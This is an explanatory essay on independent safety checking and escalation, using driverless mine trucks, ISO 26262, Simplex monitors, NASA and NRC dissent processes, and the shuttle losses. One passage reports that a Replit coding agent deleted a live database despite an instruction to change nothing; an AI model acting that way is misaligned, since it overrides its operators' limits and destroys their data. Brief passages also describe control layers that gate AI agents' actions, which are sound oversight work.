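ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It grades hazards from A to D by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), with D the most demanding. Its "confirmation measures" are reviews, audits and assessments of the safety work, and 42HOW, in *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, explains their four levels of independence:

- **I0:** the company should carry out the check, and if it does, somebody other than the author must do it.
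- **I1:** the company must carry out the check, using somebody other than the author.
- **I2:** the checker must come from another team and report to a different immediate manager.
- **I3:** the checker must come from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product.

The final safety assessment requires I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. The review of the hazard analysis requires I3 at every level, because that analysis sets the ASIL. Otherwise, a team that underestimated the hazard could lower the independence required for every later check.

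These levels apply only to confirmation measures. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) compares ISO 26262 with DO-254, the standard for aircraft electronics. It finds the two equally strong on checking the development process, but ISO 26262 weaker on verification, partly because it does not require independence there. The paper was written before the current edition of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) appeared, and ISO has marked that edition for revision.

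UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products whose third edition dates from 2023, has no such scale of independence. The company builds a safety case, audits it, and then has an independent assessor examine it. The assessor may work for the same company if they are sufficiently independent of the people who built the product. This approach suits machines whose risks do not fit existing tables, but it leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

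The table shows who may check the builders under each standard and whether that checker would be enough for the mine's proposal to raise its trucks' speed from 40 to 50 km/h.

| Who checks the builders | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | UL 4600 | Enough for the haul trucks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague who did not do the work | SIL 1, and sometimes SIL 2 | I0 or I1 | The company's own audit | No |
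| Someone with a different immediate manager | No separate grade | I2 | The company's own audit | No |
| A separate department | Preferred at SIL 2, the minimum at SIL 3 | I3 | Independent assessor, if sufficiently separate | Only if the design is simple and familiar |
| An organisation with its own management and resources | Preferred at SIL 3, required at SIL 4 | I3 | Independent assessor | Yes |

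ISO 26262 covers mass-produced road vehicles, so it would not apply to the haul trucks. The last column therefore follows IEC 61508, although a real mine operator would also consult standards written for mining machinery.

A pickup at the mine may carry three people, and a collision could kill them all. Where several people could die, the 1997 table calls for at least an independent department, or an independent organisation if the design is complex or new. Driverless trucks are complex, and this fleet has never run at 50 km/h, so an independent organisation is the better choice. The mine's safety team might not qualify, because it answers to the same general manager as production. A safety unit at the parent company, with its own budget, would probably qualify.

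### Three lines in a bank

Engineering standards give little guidance on who checks the safety team. Banks address the equivalent question with the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. The first line is the operating units, such as the lending desk, which take risks and manage them day to day. The second line is the risk function, which advises the operating units, monitors them and challenges their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board.

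A bank using this model restricts each line:

- The lending desk may not set its own risk limits or approve its own exceptions to them.
- The risk function may not run the business it monitors. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, advised in *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) that a chief risk officer should have no responsibility for earning revenue.
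- Internal auditors may not make management decisions or design the controls they will later audit. The profession's rules also discourage them from auditing an activity they ran within the past year.

At the mine, the utility team is the first line and the safety team is the second. An internal auditor could check whether the safety team ran the wet-ramp tests before it approved a new speed, or just signed the form. The auditor could not approve the speed, because then nobody would be left to audit that decision.

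A company can adopt the three lines model and still have a risk function less independent than an I3 reviewer, because the institute treats the second line as part of management and lets a company blend its work with the first line's. Researchers have also proposed the model for AI companies.

### Two control systems in one plant

Engineers also separate performance from safety inside the machine. A chemical plant's ordinary control system keeps the process productive by adjusting valves, pumps and heaters. A second system, the safety instrumented system, shuts the process down if a measurement crosses a limit and otherwise does not intervene.

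IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 to process plants, treats the ordinary control system and the shutdown system as separate. Unless the control system meets the safety standard, a fault in it must not be able to disable the shutdown system. Suppose a reactor has a single pressure sensor, which sticks at a normal reading. The controller keeps heating the reactor, and a shutdown system that used the same sensor would not stop it. Lundteigen gives the example of a shutdown system that compares three pressure sensors and must act within half a second when two of them read high.

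The safety requirements specification should state the trip points, which are the limits at which the system acts. Lundteigen lists what else belongs there, including response times, the rules for bypassing the system and the highest acceptable rate of false shutdowns. This rate matters to the utility team because each false shutdown interrupts production. Agreeing on it in advance is better than letting operators decide, after repeated false alarms, that the shutdown system is too sensitive. The set of IEC 61511 standards that IEC (2026) sells includes the 2016 edition of the main part, with a 2017 amendment.

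### When a simpler controller takes over

A vehicle may have to steer or brake before it is safe, so an off switch is not enough. In the Simplex design, a complex, high-performance controller drives until a safety monitor finds that the vehicle is about to leave the conditions from which a simpler controller could recover. The simpler controller then takes over. Aviation engineers call the general approach run-time assurance.

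Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) extend Simplex to automated vehicles in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*. They note that the main controller can carry a lower integrity level because a monitor is responsible for detecting violations. The utility team can then improve the main controller often without proving that each new version is safe by itself.

At the mine, the monitor might use this rule to decide when to take over:

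D = vt + v²/2a + m

D is the distance from the obstacle at which the monitor must act. The middle term is the braking distance used earlier, t is the delay before the brakes take effect, and m is a safety margin. Suppose a truck is travelling towards a parked pickup at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, where t is 0.5 seconds, a is the wet-road figure of 2 m/s², and m is 3 metres.

1. At 40 metres, the monitor's radar detects the pickup. The main controller's camera software has mistaken it for a cloud of dust, so the truck keeps going.
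2. The monitor calculates D as 5 + 25 + 3, or 33 metres. It leaves the main controller in charge because there is still room for it to brake.
3. After another 0.7 seconds the truck is 33 metres from the pickup and has not slowed. The monitor disconnects the main controller and hands the truck to a backup controller that can only brake in a straight line.
4. The truck travels 5 metres before the brakes take effect and another 25 while braking. It stops 3 metres short of the pickup.
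5. The truck stays stopped until a person has checked the road and reset the system, so the main controller cannot simply drive on.

At 40 km/h, D is about 39.4 metres, just within the radar's 40-metre range. At 50 km/h it is about 58 metres, so the monitor would have to act before it could detect the pickup. Even with the dry-road deceleration of 2.5 m/s², D would be about 48.5 metres. The utility team therefore cannot reach 50 km/h by improving the main controller alone. It needs a longer-range radar for the monitor, better brakes or weaker limits.

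The teams could divide the parts like this:

| Part | Who answers for it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller | Utility team | Utility team, if the monitor's assumptions still hold |
| Safety monitor and backup controller | Safety team sets the requirements and checks the result; engineers who did not write the main controller build both | Those engineers, after the safety team approves |
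| Deceleration, delay and margin used in the rule | Technical authority in the safety team | The technical authority, after an independent review |
| Brakes | Utility team maintains them to the safety team's requirement | Utility team, after the safety team approves |

If the safety team wrote the monitor's software itself, it would need someone else to check its work, for the same reason the utility team does.

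The brakes need special care because both controllers depend on them. Törngren and colleagues assume that the vehicle's basic steering and braking can largely compensate for their own faults, but accept that some faults, such as a flat tyre, will be exceptions. They also point out that stopping in a tunnel or a fast lane can be dangerous. A backup controller that can pull over safely must perceive more of its surroundings, which makes it more complex and harder to check.

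### Who may change the limits

A monitor protects people only if its limits are right. An engineer could change the margin from 3 metres to zero without touching the main controller, and the truck would still behave normally on most days. Lundteigen's examples of software requirements therefore include letting only authorised people change safety settings, and protecting configuration changes with a password and a log.

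At the mine, the utility team should be able to propose new limits but not install them. It would submit its test results to the technical authority, who would calculate how the change affects the stopping distance and have an independent reviewer check the result. Temporary bypasses need the same control. A mechanic may have to disable the monitor to move a truck in the workshop, but the bypass should expire before the truck returns to the road.

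*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents. One program proposes an action, a second scores its safety, and a third decides whether to allow it. In the paper's example, a hospital's AI assistant drafts a reply to a patient who asks whether to keep taking a medicine after a possible side effect. If the safety score is too uncertain, or reviewers have checked too few cases of that kind, the third program withholds the reply and sends the case for review.

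Changes to the thresholds go out in numbered, digitally signed updates, with test results and a way to restore the previous version. This lets a company correct a safety failure without retraining the agent, and lets an auditor see which limits applied on a given day. Malomgré and Simoens have demonstrated the design in two scenarios but do not yet have evidence for all the uses they describe. A signature proves only who approved a threshold, so it gives no protection if the utility team holds the signing key.

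### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Two controllers, or two teams, give the most protection when they fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions of the same program written separately by different people fail independently. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by letting such versions vote, which helps only if most versions are right when one is wrong.

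Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked separately from one specification, and each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program.

The versions were good individually. Six never failed, and on average a version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often, and on two inputs eight versions failed. Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which loses precision.

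The experiment involved students and a single program, so the factor of ten does not carry over to other software. Critics also objected that the students had not followed a full method for keeping versions different. The result is still strong evidence against assuming independence merely because people worked separately. Törngren and colleagues note that aviation guidance discourages relying mainly on separately written versions, because their benefit is hard to measure.

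Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for everyone. If θ is the chance that a separately written program fails on a particular input, the chance that two such programs fail together on a random input is:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Unless every input is equally hard, two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

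Suppose the mine is dusty a tenth of the time, and two separately written detection programs each miss a pickup 0.1% of the time in clear air and 9.1% of the time in dust. Each misses 1% overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss once in 10,000 encounters. Because dust impairs both programs, they both miss about once in 1,200. Pairing either program with a radar that missed 1% of pickups regardless of dust would bring the figure back to one in 10,000.

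Separate teams face the same problem when they share a specification, data or training. If the specification covers only pickups, as the mine's earlier one did, both teams may overlook people on foot. If the safety team tests the monitor on recordings that the utility team collected on clear days, both will be too optimistic about dust. Engineers on both teams who learned the same braking formula may forget that a loaded truck takes longer to stop going downhill. Teams can share these errors even when they work for different companies and meet the strictest grade of independence, because the grades mainly concern management and resources.

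A safety team can reduce the overlap by listing the hazards before it reads the utility team's list, keeping some test recordings that the utility team has never seen, and choosing sensors with different weaknesses. These measures cost money, duplicate some work, and can be taken too far. Törngren and colleagues want the main controller and its supervisor to avoid failing for the same reason, but they also want the two designs to agree well enough that the supervisor takes over only when it needs to. If the monitor and the main controller disagree too often about what is on the road, trucks will keep stopping unnecessarily, and the utility team will press for looser limits.

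## How is a disagreement between the two teams decided?

When the utility team asks for looser limits and the safety team refuses, someone has to decide. An escalation path is a fixed route for taking an unresolved disagreement to a higher decision-maker. Without one, the team that controls the machines tends to get its way, because it can carry on while the other team looks for someone who can intervene.

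Suppose the utility team at the mine has fitted the safety monitor with a new radar that detects a pickup at 60 metres in clear weather. At 50 km/h the monitor has to act when the pickup is 58 metres away, so the utility team asks again for the higher limit. The safety team has found that heavy rain cuts the radar's range to 52 metres. The utility team answers that such rain is rare and that dispatchers can slow the trucks when it falls. The safety team doubts that the dispatchers will react in time.

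The mine's requirement assumes a wet road but uses the radar's range from clear-weather tests, so the proposal meets it and the utility team needs no waiver from the braking specialist. The general manager still has to decide whether to accept the risk.

### From objection to decision

The mine's path might run like this:

1. On Monday, the safety team objects in writing. Any written objection that the teams have not settled within two working days goes up automatically, so nobody has to choose to start a fight.
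2. On Wednesday, the safety team notifies the general manager, the head of production and the parent company's safety unit. Because the parent company knows, the general manager cannot quietly shelve the case.
3. By Friday, the teams submit one joint document. It gives the facts they agree on (58 metres needed, 60 available in clear weather, 52 in heavy rain), then each side's position, reasons and recommendation.
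4. The general manager has until the following Friday to decide. If that day passes without a decision, the case goes to the parent company, where either team may also appeal.
5. The trucks stay at 40 km/h throughout.
6. The general manager signs a record containing the decision, the evidence, the losing side's objection, any conditions, and the date on which the permission expires.

The general manager might settle on 45 km/h. At that speed the monitor needs about 48 metres, which the radar provides even in heavy rain.

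### Formal dissent at NASA and the NRC

NASA (2023) describes a similar process, called Formal Dissent, in the directive that governs the whole agency. Staff who disagree with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a recorded dissent. The parties then establish which facts they agree on and present their positions together to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied may appeal level by level, as far as the Administrator. A manager who overrules a lower-level decision has to explain why to the person who raised the issue and to the managers above.

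The technical authorities guide dissents through these steps, according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023). NASA's older training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), also provide for notifying the manager two levels up and for raising urgent cases orally. Writing the joint document may end the disagreement. If it does not, the next manager receives the issue in a form that allows a quick decision, according to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*.

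The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, also investigates disagreements. Under the rules in NRC (2023), an employee or contractor who disputes an established agency position can submit a "differing professional opinion". On the form, the submitter states the position in dispute, their own view, the likely consequences if the agency rejects that view, and possible alternatives. They also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and may suggest members for a review panel.

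A panel of specialists with no stake in the disagreement examines it and reports to a senior manager, who decides. Employees can appeal, but contractors cannot. The 2023 goals were 135 business days for a decision and 77 more for an appeal, or nearly ten months altogether. A separate procedure, called non-concurrence, covers positions still in draft.

| | Haul-truck dispute | NASA formal dissent | NRC differing professional opinion, 2023 rules |
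|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A written objection, unsettled after two working days | A staff member's request | A written submission against an established position |
| Submitted | One joint document | Agreed facts and both positions | The submitter's form, then the panel's report |
| Who decides | General manager, then parent company | Next level of management, up to the Administrator | Office director or regional administrator, then the executive director or the Commission |
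| Time allowed | Under two weeks | No fixed limit | Goal of 135 business days, plus 77 for an appeal |
| Meanwhile | Trucks stay at 40 km/h | No general rule | The position stands, though senior officials may act on an immediate danger |

POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a survey of dissent channels across the US government, distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a dissent from those that investigate and resolve it. The NRC's channel is the second kind because it has a panel. NASA's managers must also reach a decision, but under the formal steps they judge between two prepared arguments.

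### What happens in the meantime

While a dispute is unresolved, the operation either stops or continues, and this default matters more when the procedure is slow. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case in which an emergency diesel generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. The reactor's licence allowed it to run for 10 days with only one of its two generators. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, and the NRC agreed. NRC staff filed differing professional opinions against the approval only after it had been granted. Even a review that met the NRC's later goal of 135 business days would have ended months after the 62 days ran out.

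The mine can estimate the collision risk during such a wait. Suppose it raised the speed limit to 50 km/h and then took 135 business days, or 27 weeks, to consider the objection. At two shifts a day, that is 378 shifts. If the chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000 per shift, the chance of at least one before the decision is about 31%. A review lasting 21 business days would reduce that chance to about 6%.

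The default also affects who wants a quick decision. While the trucks stay at 40 km/h, the head of production does, and has good reason to hand over data. If the trucks are already running at 50 km/h, the head of production benefits from delay, because the mine hauls more ore each time the meeting is postponed.

Some operations have no safe state to fall back on. In 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule lost five thrusters while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA could not put off the problem indefinitely, because the crew needed a spacecraft to come home in. It could still refuse to bring them back on Starliner until there was good enough evidence that it was safe, and it eventually brought the capsule back empty.

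NASA never declared a mishap during the Starliner flight. Its safety advisory panel found that this left staff unsure who had authority to decide and who owned the risk, as SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports. Damage above $2 million qualifies as a Type A mishap, the most serious class, and Starliner's costs were more than 100 times that amount. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, attributed the omission to concern for the programme's reputation. NASA (2026) applied the label about a year and a half later. A trigger works better if it is tied to an event than if it depends on a manager making an embarrassing declaration.

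### Who may accept a risk, and who may stop work

The mine sends every serious dispute to the same general manager. The US Department of Defense instead matches the decision-maker's rank to the size of the risk. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), sorts each hazard by how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. The risk levels for a hazard that could kill are listed below, with the officials the department's acquisition policy has traditionally named for each.

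| How likely a fatal accident is over the system's life | Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen at some time, or more often | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| Unlikely but possible | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| So unlikely that one can assume it will not happen | Medium | The programme manager |

A hazard that could kill someone counts as low risk only if the designers eliminate it. A representative of the system's future users must also formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. At the mine, that person might represent the staff who drive the pickups.

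This arrangement keeps small decisions away from executives, but it gives the utility team a reason to estimate low, because a lower estimate needs a less senior signature. Somebody outside the team should therefore check the estimate first, as with the hazard analysis in ISO 26262.

Stop-work authority covers dangers too urgent to wait for approval. Since 2013, US rules for offshore oil and gas have required operators to let any worker stop a task that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or major environmental harm, without fear of reprisal. Whoever receives the order must comply at once. Only the person with ultimate authority over work on the facility may allow the task to resume, and must record the decision in writing.

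Any worker can stop the job, but only one person can restart it. A mechanic at the mine could use this power to halt a truck with mud on its sensors. The power is less suited to the argument over 50 km/h, because nobody is in immediate danger while the trucks stay at 40. NASA also treated its safety staff's power to "suspend work" separately from dissent.

### Rules agreed in advance

Two teams can avoid many disputes by agreeing beforehand on what evidence will stop an operation. Google uses an error budget to do this for the reliability of its online services, as its engineers explain in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). Product managers set a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and a monitoring system that neither team controls measures the result. The remaining 0.1% is the budget, so a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them.

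Developers can release features as long as some of the error budget remains. In the example policy in *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), if a service exceeds its four-week error budget, all releases except urgent and security fixes stop until the service meets its target again. The reliability engineers do not have to argue that a release is dangerous. Developers also have a reason to test more carefully when little of the budget is left, because a bad release would delay the next one.

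Failed web requests are frequent and do little harm, so Google can budget for a certain number of them. The mine cannot accept a quota of collisions, but it could set one for events that come before them. It might permit 50 km/h as long as the safety monitor takes over from the main controller no more than five times in two weeks. At the sixth takeover, the speed limit would return to 40 km/h until the teams had found the cause.

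*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of rule for AI systems that run business operations. It would expand a system's autonomy only where each safeguard has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a named person who handles escalation. Choosing the signal is the difficult part. In *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, Iyer (2026) argues that conventional alarms detect errors, but an AI agent can do harm without causing one. Iyer cites a real case from 2025, in which a coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing. The paper's findings about which failures teams would miss, however, come from a model of how teams work, not from observing them.

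The trucks could have the same weakness. If the monitor also fails to detect a person on foot, it does not take over, and a near miss uses none of the budget. People may also disagree about which takeovers count, since the utility team would like to classify some as false alarms. Even an automatic rule therefore needs a way to escalate disputes. Google's example policy sends those about the calculation to the chief technology officer.

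### The arithmetic of two approvals

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz showed how to calculate the effect of a second approval. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs every reviewer's approval, with a polyarchy, in which any one approval is enough. If two reviewers each independently approve a project with probability p, it passes the hierarchy with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than the polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

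Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of hazardous changes and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones.

| Rule | Hazardous changes that go ahead | Safe changes wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% |
| Either may approve | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |

The default determines which of the last two rows applies during a dispute. If the trucks wait, they speed up only after both teams approve. If the trucks speed up in the meantime, one team's approval is enough, and hazardous changes get through nine times as often.

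The 4% figure depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 10% of hazards are invisible to both, perhaps because neither team has data from heavy rain, and that each reviewer still misses 20% overall. Each must then miss one in nine of the visible hazards, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that both miss a hazard is:

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11

The second approval now reduces missed hazards from 20% to about 11% rather than to 4%. A third reviewer with the same blind spot would reduce them only to about 10%, and would raise the share of safe changes wrongly stopped to 27%. The "third key" once proposed for space shuttle launches would have added little protection if its holder had seen only what the other two saw.

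Better information reduces missed hazards far more than another approver does. If the safety team gets the rain data and can detect the hidden tenth of hazards as well as it detects the rest, it misses one in nine of all hazards. The share that both teams miss falls to about 2%, even though the utility team is no better than before. So a mine that can afford either another approver or full access to the truck logs for its safety team, but not both, should buy the access.

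SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* lists selective data sharing among the causes of mistrust between NASA and Boeing on the Starliner programme. Scientific American reports that staff outside Boeing and NASA's Commercial Crew Program felt particularly excluded.

### Does a veto cost too much time?

The NRC's experience supports the complaint that vetoes cause delay. Mike King, its executive director for operations, told Nuclear News (*NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026) that the agency had been slow to resolve dissents and that many were not very important to safety. AI companies face the same complaint when someone asks to delay a release, as has happened at OpenAI.

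Much of the NRC's delay, however, came from how it organised the work. Staff handled dissents on top of their normal jobs until March 2026, when the agency began assigning people to work on nothing else until they finished, checking whether it had already answered the same point, and ranking each case by its importance to safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had argued for matching effort to safety significance. The NRC's new target for a differing professional opinion is 11 to 21 business days, down from 135. Two trial cases under the non-concurrence procedure averaged 7.5 business days, compared with 59 historically.

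Two cases are too few to show whether faster reviews catch as many mistakes. The NRC also made the change under pressure from Congress and the White House to speed up licensing, which gives its managers a reason to rank an objection as minor. A company that copies the idea should not let the team that wants to go ahead rank the objections. The formal process delays little of the NRC's work, since staff use it about ten times a year or less, compared with thousands of decisions.

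### Will anyone use it?

Ten dissents a year may mean either that staff settle nearly everything informally or that they are afraid to object. POGO found few public examples of dissent channels changing a policy, which would discourage anyone worried that objecting could hurt their career.

Starliner shows that people can fall silent even when they have a formal way to object. Roberto (2026) quotes NASA's report on the flight, which found that technical authorities and others felt managers undervalued or ignored their views. They believed the programme's leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone, which resulted in "organizational silence". Astronomy reports that colleagues berated safety engineers on muted microphones.

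A dissent route can also be weaker if it opens only after a decision, because leaders form their views before then. During Starliner's flight, NASA officials said that there was no decision yet and so nothing to dissent from, according to The Space Review. The NRC's non-concurrence procedure covers the period before a decision. In one paper on reactor inspections, for example, NRC staff told the commissioners about a non-concurrence that they had considered while drafting the paper.

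Rules against reprisal help, and the NRC also lets a manager submit a dissent for an employee who wants to stay anonymous. Procedures that don't depend on an employee's courage help more. If the mine needs the safety team's signature before it raises the speed limit, a nervous engineer can keep the trucks at 40 km/h by not signing, whereas if the team has only a veto, the trucks speed up unless the engineer objects. An error budget goes further, because it stops the operation without anyone having to object.

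### The person at the top

The person who makes the final decision is usually also responsible for performance. According to NASA, its technical authorities have separate funding, but the associate administrator oversees both them and the programmes they check. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former employees sent a formal dissent to NASA's interim administrator about changes that FLYING reports the White House had dictated. The interim administrator had the final say on the dissent and was unlikely to reverse the changes.

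Even an unbiased manager can wrongly learn from experience to overrule the safety team. Suppose the mine considers 1,000 changes, of which 50 are hazardous, and the two teams review them independently with the error rates in the table above. The utility team approves 855 safe changes and 10 hazardous ones. The safety team then objects to about 86 of the safe ones and 8 of the hazardous ones. A general manager who overruled every objection would be right more than nine times in ten, but would let through all 8 hazardous changes that the safety team had caught. A safety team should therefore not be judged by how often its objections prove unnecessary.

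Someone still has to weigh ore production against danger, and a manager responsible only for safety would have little reason to approve anything. The Starliner case gives some support for keeping the decision with senior managers. According to The Space Review, Isaacman considered leadership and decision-making more troubling than the hardware faults. But the report that Roberto quotes records that governance intervention forced more data analysis before the final decision about the crew, and the astronauts did not return in the damaged capsule.

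The better remedy is to limit what that manager can do alone. At the mine, the general manager can accept a remaining risk but cannot waive the braking requirement, raise the speed while the dispute is open, or keep the parent company from seeing the objection. Outsiders can also use the written record to examine the decision later. For example, in a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur gave the NRC 15 days to hand over every staff dissent about its current reforms, along with management's reply to each.

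## What did NASA's two shuttle losses show about its safety offices?

NASA had safety offices when it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and more when it lost Columbia in 2003. Each accident killed all seven people aboard. Investigators concluded both times that the safety staff had been too weak to restrain the people running the flights. After Columbia, they proposed a different arrangement, which NASA still uses in modified form.

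### Offices that depended on the programmes

In the early 1960s NASA's human spaceflight programme funded the agency's office for reliability and quality. By 1963 the office had disappeared from the organisation charts, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts. Congress then created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a committee of mostly outside experts that still advises NASA. Congress also ordered the agency to set up separate safety offices at its headquarters and its human spaceflight centres, but their funding remained tied to the programmes they were meant to oversee.

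Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on a cold January morning, when hot gas escaped past a rubber seal in a booster rocket joint. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, found that NASA and the booster's manufacturer had seen the joint behave unexpectedly on earlier flights and had come to accept the risk. NASA had also required the manufacturer to prove that launching was unsafe, when it should have required proof that it was safe. The commission called the safety system "silent". Among other faults, safety staff did too little to track trends and took no part in critical discussions.

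The commission asked for an office whose head would report to NASA's Administrator, hold "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency, and be independent of the programmes. NASA opened a headquarters safety office in July 1986, a month after the commission reported, but did not give its head that direct authority. Each spaceflight centre kept its own safety organisation, which answered to the centre's director. NASA also abolished the post of chief engineer, whose holder had overseen safety since the Apollo fire.

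In 1990 the General Accounting Office (GAO) examined how NASA funded its safety offices. The headquarters office was new and separate, but the offices at the field centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to judge. GAO concluded that NASA still lacked "an independent and effective safety organization" and called for central funding. Most of NASA's safety managers apparently agreed. NASA had not centralised the funding when Columbia made its last flight in 2003.

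Cost cutting weakened the safety offices further. In 1996 NASA began handing shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. NASA dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections and relied more on the contractor to find and track problems. The advisory panel reviewed the contract that November and found that the arrangement had not created unacceptable risks.

Three years later, in 1999, after several close calls, the NASA-appointed Shuttle Independent Assessment Team was much less reassuring. It warned that managers were using past success to justify taking more risk, and that the safety organisation was not independent enough. NASA formed another team to respond, which recommended removing barriers to communication and building a culture of trust. The advice was sensible, but it left the safety offices dependent on the programmes for money.

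### The third key

In July 2002 a task force working with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told NASA that the agency had no truly independent safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission. NASA and its operating contractor both certified that the shuttle was ready before each flight. The task force suggested giving a third "key" to an independent safety function, so that no launch could go ahead without its consent. NASA had not done this when Columbia took off on its last flight six months later.

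The extra sign-off might not have stopped Columbia's launch. Two flights earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off a shuttle's fuel tank and hit a booster rocket, but nobody discussed it at Columbia's flight readiness review. An official who relied on that review would have heard nothing alarming. The main problem database was little help because it included only foam strikes that somebody had declared anomalies. The most urgent evidence of danger appeared after the launch, when it was too late to withhold approval.

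The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the third key an imperfect solution and wanted an independent function that could also intervene during a flight. It warned that extra layers of protection add complexity and are not always the best choice.

### Columbia's last flight

Foam struck Columbia's left wing during its launch on 16 January 2003. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. The damage from the January strike let hot gas into the wing when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up.

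During the flight, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team tried to work out how badly the foam had damaged the shuttle. The team had a vague charter and little direct contact with the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight. The engineers asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit. Managers refused, because they had decided before anyone finished the analysis that the strike was not dangerous. The engineers then had to prove the strike was dangerous without the pictures that could have shown it. NASA had reversed the burden of proof in the same way before Challenger's launch.

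Without pictures, the engineers relied on a computer model called Crater. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. The Boeing engineers who ran the model had recently taken over the work from a more experienced group in California, and nobody asked that group for help. The Boeing engineers reported that the strike was far outside the test data, but they put the figures at the bottom of a crowded slide. They briefed the engineers supporting the flight for 40 minutes, and the Mission Management Team then spent three minutes on the subject.

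Other engineers, at the Johnson and Langley centres, shared their worries in emails that never reached the managers. Some of them worked after hours to simulate landings with burst tyres, and the board took this as a sign that they were reluctant to raise the matter officially.

Safety staff belonged to all the main groups that dealt with the strike, including the Mission Management Team, but the board found them largely silent. They could not do their own detailed analyses, so in a meeting they could either approve the programme's analysis or argue against people who nearly always had more information. Challenging the programme was also awkward because it paid for their work. NASA's programmes bought safety services from the centres, so a programme's budget affected how much checking it received.

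The reporting lines also overlapped. The head of the shuttle safety division at Johnson held four roles at once, serving the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. The division head's duties included running a pre-launch safety review for headquarters, which meant giving an independent opinion of their own work.

Judged by Woods's four requirements, these staff were involved in the decisions, at least on paper, but they were neither independent nor well informed. The board also found that NASA had separated its system safety engineers too far from the mainstream engineers to influence the shuttle's design. The safety staff thus had serious drawbacks of both integration and separation, because they depended on the programme for money but had little effect on its engineering.

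Investigators who know how a flight ended can easily read too much into a quiet meeting, since many meetings before safe flights were probably just as quiet. But hindsight doesn't account for the evidence of weak funding and authority, because reviewers reported those problems in 1986, 1990, 1999 and 2002, before Columbia was lost.

A more independent safety office would still have needed both the power to order the pictures and engineers who could interpret them. After the accident, the board fired foam at sample wing panels. It wrote that in an agency with a strong safety culture, safety experts would have had the authority to run such tests beforehand.

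### Submarines, reactors and rockets

The board compared the shuttle programme with three organisations that it thought managed dangerous technology well. The first was SUBSAFE, the flood-prevention programme that the US Navy set up two months after it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963. The Navy limited how deep each submarine could dive until inspectors had recertified it. A SUBSAFE programme manager who wants to relax a requirement needs the consent of two other organisations, the one that owns the requirement and the one that verifies compliance.

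The Navy grants few SUBSAFE waivers. The shuttle programme listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had issued waivers for 3,233 of them, about three-quarters. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace the part, so many of the waivers may have been unavoidable. But more than a third of them had not been reviewed in the previous ten years, during which the shuttles had aged and managers had learned more about their faults.

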